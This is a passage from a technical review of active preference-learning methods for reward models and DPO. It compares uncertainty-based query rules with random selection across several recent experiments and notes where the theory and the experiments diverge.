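The experiments support the query method more than the response model. In simulations with four features, the method estimated the user's position better than random queries, and better than an earlier method when the noise was high. Nadagouda and colleagues also tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using three users with between 837 and 1,874 stored comparisons each. A fast version of the method predicted preferences about as well as checking every available pair. That result concerns computing time and doesn't show that the new response model beats the ordinary one. The method also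 gave the lowest tracking error when tuning a simulated robot, but the simulated labeller became more reliable as the difference in quality grew, contrary to the response model. None of the experiments measured how people's reliability changes with the distance between items.

Other evidence from human labels is discouraging but hard to interpret. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly uses simulated labels that always favour the behaviour with the higher reward, but it also tests crowd-sourced labels on control tasks. With those labels, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with actively chosen queries than with random ones. Unreliable answers on close pairs or disagreement among the annotators could explain these results.

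### When the labeller has no preference

A project can let labellers say they have no preference. Suppose a labeller perceives the reward difference with logistic noise and states a preference only if the perceived difference is larger than 1. At an exact tie, 46% of answers are then "no preference". The information per question is 0.29, slightly more than the 0.25 from a forced choice, because the answer also shows that the difference is small. If the project forces a choice and these labellers flip a coin when they have no preference, the information drops to 0.15. Dropping the "no preference" answers and fitting the ordinary model to the rest makes small reward differences look about 46% larger than they are.

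The option also changes which pairs need more labels. If labellers can't tell two responses apart, getting their order right has little value, so a learner might accept either order whenever the true difference is below some tolerance τ. It can then stop asking about a pair once the interval either excludes zero or lies between −τ and τ, and any interval with a half-width of at most τ/2 meets one of these conditions. In the example with 100 separate weights, a tolerance of 0.5 reduces the widest-interval rule's total from 10,000 to 400 and the greedy rule's from 200 to 104. The greedy rule's advantage falls from a factor of fifty to about four. Much of the case against the widest-interval rule therefore depends on caring about differences that labellers barely notice.

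That conclusion holds only if a near-tie means indifference. Labellers might prefer B to C 52.5% of the time because everyone finds them almost equal, or because 52.5% of people strongly prefer B and the rest strongly prefer C. If each label comes from a different person, a forced choice gives the same data in both cases. If labellers could answer "no preference", they would do so often in the first case and hardly ever in the second. In the second case, more labels on the pair would measure how many people hold each view, which a single shared reward function can't represent.

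## Does uncertainty-driven selection beat random selection on language models?

Several teams have directly tested query rules on language models by collecting preference data once with the rule and once at random, training a model on each dataset and comparing the results. Active selection did better in the early experiments. But in a much larger experiment from 2026, a pure uncertainty rule was about as good as random selection for training reward models and clearly worse for fine-tuning language models.

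### The early results

Das and colleagues tested a practical version of APO, their widest-pair rule, on two tasks. In the easier one, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier always labelled the more positive completion as preferred. A reward model trained on the 5% of the 5,000-pair pool that APO picked was more accurate on held-out pairs than one trained on a random 40%. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 against two reward models, one trained on 10% of the pool picked by APO and the other on a random 40%. The APO version won 60% of the comparisons.

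This eightfold saving occurred in a nearly ideal case for the method. Sentiment alone decides every label, and the labeller is always consistent, so a few well-chosen pairs may be enough to find the right direction.

The other task used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Das and colleagues scored the dataset's responses with a Mistral-7B reward model and sorted the pairs by how far the chosen response outscored the rejected one. Their training pool had 8,000 pairs: 4,500 near-ties with a score difference between −1 and 1, 2,500 pairs with a difference between 1 and 3, and 1,000 with a difference above 3. Near-ties made up 56% of the pool, compared with 43% of all the sorted pairs. With 2,000 labels each, APO again beat random selection 60 to 40, according to the same Mistral-7B model.

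Das and colleagues argue that random selection is more likely to hurt on such a pool. APO can't identify near-ties directly, but it favors pairs with long feature differences, and responses that differ more in their features probably also differ more in quality. APO may therefore have won partly by picking fewer near-ties, which would have little to do with uncertainty. Ranking the pairs by the length of z alone would have tested this. The categories also exclude pairs in which the rejected response scored more than 1 higher, so the pool apparently left out the labels that looked most wrong.

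A 60% win rate over 2,000 prompts has a sampling error of about one percentage point, not counting differences between training runs. Other results on the same Anthropic dataset conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues found APO no better than random selection with simulated labellers, while Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat both.

Ji and colleagues adapted their threshold rule to DPO. Their method, ADPO, requests a label only when the language model is unsure which response is better. For the other pairs, it uses the model's own prediction as the label. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta on a dataset of about 62,000 stored preferences. With about half the labels, ADPO scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard benchmarks than ordinary DPO did with all of them. This shows that half the labels were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that selecting pairs by uncertainty helped, because a random half with the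 same self-labelling might have done as well.

Other early work used selection rules that later experiments retested. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) chose queries by the language model's uncertainty about its output and its confidence in the predicted preference. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks. Mehta and colleagues also used estimated uncertainty to select data for fine-tuning.

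### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answered about 61,000 prompts, giving 435 possible pairs per prompt. Each rule picked one pair for each prompt. A language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won.

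Every prompt gets exactly one label under every rule, so the rules choose pairs but not prompts. The experiment therefore can't test Das and colleagues' main argument against random selection, which is that it can miss a rare prompt.

To estimate uncertainty, Melikidze and colleagues put 20 small neural networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model. Each head predicts a reward from the same features. The average of the 20 predictions is the estimated reward, and the upper and lower bounds are 1 or 2 standard deviations above and below it. After every batch of 64 labels, all the heads train on the labels collected so far. The frozen model was a strong 4-billion-parameter reward model, so its features were already informative about preferences. A project collecting its first labels may not have a model like this.

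The pure uncertainty rule is called InfoMax. If responses a and b have upper bounds $u_a, u_b$ and lower bounds $l_a, l_b$, InfoMax picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\sigma(u_a-l_b)-\sigma(l_a-u_b).$$

This is the width of the interval for the chance that a beats b. It differs from the widths in the theorems in two ways. First, it measures uncertainty in the probability of winning rather than in the reward difference. If the reward difference is uncertain by 2 in either direction, the interval has a width of 0.76 when the estimated difference is 0 but only 0.12 when it is 4, so InfoMax tends to pick pairs with similar estimated rewards.

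InfoMax also adds up the uncertainty of the two responses. Suppose two responses are almost identical, and their scores vary widely between heads, but each head gives both responses about the same score. The reward difference is then nearly certain, and its width in the linear theory would be close to zero, but InfoMax would still treat the pair as very uncertain. The training loss discourages heads from drifting up or down together, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Maximum-Informative-Pair, Saha and Gopalan's dueling algorithm, also discards unpromising responses before selecting the widest pair, whereas InfoMax selects from all 30.

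Melikidze and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each finished dataset. They trained one as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. They trained the other with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the other four tests. The last column is the average difference between the judge's scores for the winning and losing responses.

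| Rule | Pair it picks | Reward model | DPO model | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.278 | +0.046 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain pair | +0.297 | +0.016 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliable winner and its strongest rival | +0.230 | +0.016 | 0.18 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | +0.287 | +0.036 | 0.94 |
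| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.318 | +0.111 | 3.32 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses by Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.100 | +0.137 | 1.63 |
| DRTS | One response that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair that could have the largest difference | +0.339 | +0.120 | 2.59 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as real if it is at least 0.02 for reward models or 0.008 for DPO models. By that standard, InfoMax performed about as well as random selection for reward models and worse for DPO models. The two rules designed for low regret, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, performed worse than random selection for both types of model. The theory of low regret would predict this, since such rules keep comparing good responses with each other.

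They repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Reward model, InfoMax | Reward model, random | DPO model, InfoMax | DPO model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | +0.297 | +0.278 | +0.016 | +0.046 |
| Skywork (80,000) | +0.244 | +0.223 | +0.012 | +0.033 |
| Both combined (140,000) | +0.300 | +0.269 | +0.015 | +0.041 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | +0.306 | +0.360 | +0.020 | +0.052 |

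For reward models, InfoMax did slightly better than random selection on three sets and much worse on the largest. The averages are 0.287 and 0.283. For DPO, InfoMax did worse every time.

The small leads probably overstate the active rules' advantage. Melikidze and colleagues tuned these rules by trying up to twelve combinations of settings and keeping those with the best final scores, separately for reward models and DPO. Random selection has no such settings. When they repeated two of the active rules with different random seeds, the reward-model scores had standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.025. With that much variation, the best of twelve equally good settings would score 0.018 to 0.041 above a typical run by luck alone. InfoMax's lead on the first set of prompts, 0.019, is within that range. A real project couldn't tune its rule this way, because every attempt would need new labels.

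The same caution applies to the winners, DRTS and DeltaUCB. Over five seeds, their average gains for reward models were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from a single random run. These runs may have used different settings from those in the main table. The gains for DPO models were more stable, averaging 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than double the 0.046 for random selection.

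### Why large quality differences helped

DRTS and DeltaUCB both try to pair a good response with a bad one. DRTS draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance that one response beats the other.

Both rules rest on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this hypothesis, the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. If so, a language model could learn from two mediocre responses, provided that one was clearly better. Geng and colleagues' method, DeltaQwen, doesn't need a judge because it assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better responses than a 0.6-billion-parameter one from the same family.

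The score differences in the table fit the hypothesis fairly well. DPO gained little from selection rules with an average difference below 1, and gained at least 0.111 from those with a difference above 1.6. InfoMax was also held back because it often picked responses by small, older models, whose erratic quality made them hard to predict. The winning response in an InfoMax pair scored only 3.67 on average, barely more than the 3.56 for the losing response in a random pair.

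This seems to contradict the logistic theory, in which near-ties are the most informative. But near-ties are most informative only among pairs whose feature differences are equally long. Suppose a single feature measures quality and has a true weight of 1. A pair that differs by g in this feature also has a reward difference of g, and its label carries information about the weight equal to

$$g^2\,\sigma'(g).$$

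The squared reward difference multiplied by both responses' win probabilities is 0.06 for a difference of 0.5, 0.44 for a difference of 2.4 and 0.28 for a difference of 4. It peaks near 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Pairs with large differences can therefore be the best choice even under the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO gains also stopped rising at the largest differences, though the judge's scores are on another scale and the selection rules differ in other ways.

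DPO adds another problem because it trains directly on the responses. When two responses are equally good, DPO still makes one more likely and the other less likely, so the model learns whatever happens to distinguish them. Melikidze and colleagues similarly argue that comparing answers that differ greatly in quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two strong answers.

But a large difference isn't enough to train a good reward model. DeltaQwen produced the best DPO model and by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. All its pairs come from the same two models, so a reward model could fit the labels by recognising the larger model's style. Random pairs, which are more varied, worked much better.

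Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset. But the advantage of active selection depends on the training algorithm, and alternatives to DPO such as IPO and SimPO use different loss functions.

| Average gain | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
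|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |

With SimPO, DRTS led random selection by only 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO scored higher than DRTS pairs with DPO, but only because of their scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. A developer with random pairs might therefore gain as much from changing the training algorithm as from changing the query rule. When the model was trained with IPO on pairs chosen by InfoMax, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, fell from 76% to almost zero.

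The advantage also depends on having bad responses to choose from. In a separate test, DRTS improved the DPO model by 0.112 with responses from all 30 models, but by 0.017 with responses from only the 15 largest. With the five largest and five smallest models, the improvement was 0.090, so a project could generate a third as many responses and keep most of the benefit.

### When one model writes all the candidates

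In online DPO, the language model being trained writes new candidate responses at every step, and a judge labels some pairs of them. All the candidates come from the same model, so they are likely to differ less in quality than responses from 30 different models.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection in this setting in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges. In each run, the same judge supplied the labels and measured how often the trained model beat its starting point. Oh, Lee and colleagues separately checked whether the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks had changed.

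Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of prompts, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 as judge and the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, training on random pairs gave a win rate of 54.7%, compared with 49.0% for pairs selected by uncertainty. The uncertainty-selected pairs therefore produced no improvement over the starting model in that case.

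Active selection looked best for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With two of the reward models as judges, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points on average, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent some training runs from collapsing. In one run that collapsed, the responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing over 500 steps. The judge still rated the empty responses above the starting model's more than 70% of the time, so the run would have looked successful by win rate alone.

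This evidence is weak. Each average covers three runs, and the 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what one collapse and two normal runs would produce. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six under random selection and in three under active selection. On general instructions, Llama 3.2 3B collapsed only under active selection with one judge and only under random selection with another. Active selection may make collapse less likely, but a better judge would address the cause more directly.

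Active selection was also slow: a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, or 20.2 times as long, because the method has to generate and score extra candidates. The extra time is a serious drawback when a language model supplies labels for a cent or two each, but it matters little when an expert needs seven minutes per label.

However, the experiment tests the bandit argument only indirectly, because its selection rule never computes a confidence width. The rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated by how improbable the model's own responses are on average. From these prompts, it takes the pairs of responses with the largest predicted reward difference. High entropy means that the model's responses could vary widely, which is different from uncertainty about which response people would prefer. A request for a short story has high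 entropy even if everyone agrees on what makes a good one. As written, the entropy formula also doesn't divide by response length, so it favours prompts that lead to long answers.

The second step makes the rule more like DeltaUCB than APO. Its poor results fit Melikidze and colleagues' finding that seeking large differences helps little when candidates are similar in quality. Oh and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a well-trained model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They didn't test this directly, and they note that they tried only one active rule and no models above 7 billion parameters.

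### Selection combined with self-labelling

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, report a clearer success on mathematics and physics problems. Their method, CoAct, collects 300 labels in each of four rounds. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. CoAct takes a solution with the most common answer as the preferred response and one with the least common answer as the rejected response.

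CoAct sends two kinds of pairs to the labeller. The first kind comes from problems on which the eight answers disagree most. The second kind comes from problems on which most answers agree but which lie far, in the model's feature space, from problems the labeller has already confirmed. The second kind is meant to catch confident mistakes, which a rule based on the model's own confidence would miss. In the last round, the preferred response was wrong in more than 80% of these second pairs. CoAct trains on most of the remaining high-agreement pairs without having them labelled, and also has the model write new problems similar to those it can solve.

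GPT-5 labelled the data with access to the correct answers. The table shows accuracy after 1,200 labels. "Preference plus entropy" is one of Muldrew and colleagues' rules, and it combines uncertainty about the preference with uncertainty about the output.

| Model and test | Random | Preference plus entropy | CoAct's selection alone | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 34.6% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
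| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 12.1% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 9.6% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.6% | not reported | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 70.9% | 70.2% | not reported | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 44.1% | 52.5% | not reported | 54.0% |

Xu and colleagues' headline gains of 13.25, 8.19 and 13.16 percentage points on the three tests are relative to the untrained models. The average gains over random selection are 5.1, 3.6 and 8.1 points.

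Much of CoAct's gain over random selection comes from the extra training data. On GSM8K, the full method gained 9.0 points, but its selection without self-labelled pairs or new problems gained only 1.8. Selection alone gained nothing on MATH, and 3.9 of the 6.4 points on WebInstruct. Xu and colleagues also prove that adding self-labelled pairs helps as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but they assume that the errors are random, and the confident mistakes that CoAct tries to catch are not.

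The preference-plus-entropy rule provides the better evidence for uncertainty-driven selection in this table, because it used the same number of labels as random selection and no self-labelled data. It beat random selection in five of the six rows, by up to 8.4 points, and beat CoAct's own selection in all three rows where that figure is available. But the table doesn't report variation between runs, and the score for random selection with Llama on WebInstruct varied between 4.7% and 9.6% from round to round, so differences of a few points may be noise.

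Uncertainty-driven selection may also work unusually well with labels on mathematics. A labeller with the answer key can supply information the model lacks when its predictions are uncertain about which of two solutions is correct, but if the uncertainty is over which of two pleasant replies people prefer, the label may reflect little more than the judge's taste.

### How far the experiments are from the theorems

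The theorems treat the features as fixed, although training changes them. ActiveUltraFeedback adds a second mismatch, because it estimates uncertainty with heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter model but uses the labels to train a separate 8-billion-parameter model. Even a perfect confidence width would measure uncertainty in the smaller model, and a pair that is uncertain for that model may already be easy for the larger one.

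The ensemble doesn't provide a proven confidence interval either, and a simple case shows why. Suppose each head is a linear model with one weight, the labels are noisy scores with a standard deviation of 1, and every query measures the weight directly. Head k starts from a random weight $\theta_k$, also with a standard deviation of 1, and a ridge penalty with λ = 1 pulls it back towards that starting point. After n labels, its estimate is

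$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{\theta_k+\sum_{t=1}^n y_t}{n+1}.$$

All the heads see the same labels, so they differ only in $\theta_k$, and their standard deviation is $1/(n+1)$. The unscaled width from the linear theory is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. After 99 labels, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.01 when it should be 0.1. Doubling the bounds, as Melikidze and colleagues did for InfoMax, barely helps. Adding independent noise to each head's copy of the labels would restore the correct width in this case. Real heads are small neural networks, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. But the heads in ActiveUltraFeedback also share their labels, so any mistake in those labels will affect all of them in the same way.

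Selecting pairs in batches also weakens the rules. The proof for APO relies on updating the design matrix after every label, but the practical version takes the widest pairs for a whole batch at once. Suppose a pool has many pairs of length 2 in one direction and many of length 1.9 in a perpendicular direction. With λ = 1, a learner that updated after each label would alternate between the two directions, but a learner with batches of 100 would spend the entire first batch on one of them. It can correct this in the second batch, but with hundreds of directions and only 20 batches, it may run out of labels before covering them all. Das and colleagues found that their reward models became more accurate when they divided the same budget into more batches. Updating the matrix within a batch would avoid the problem, because the widths in V don't depend on the answers.

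None of these five teams collected new labels from people. Most of them used a classifier, a reward model or a language model as the labeller. Qwen 3 235B, the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback, agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in one test. It also gives essentially the same scores every time, so if it is wrong about a close pair, asking again doesn't help. Experiments with such judges can show which selection rule works best for training a model on the judge's preferences, but the rules might rank differently with human labellers.

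Finally, the theorems are about the accuracy of a reward model, but most of these experiments measure a fine-tuned language model. The two don't always improve together, as DeltaQwen's results show. The closest test of the uncertainty argument is therefore the comparison of reward models trained on InfoMax and random pairs, which showed little difference between them. Even that comparison averages over many prompts, so the loss at the worst prompt, which Das and colleagues' theorem bounds, would barely affect the result.
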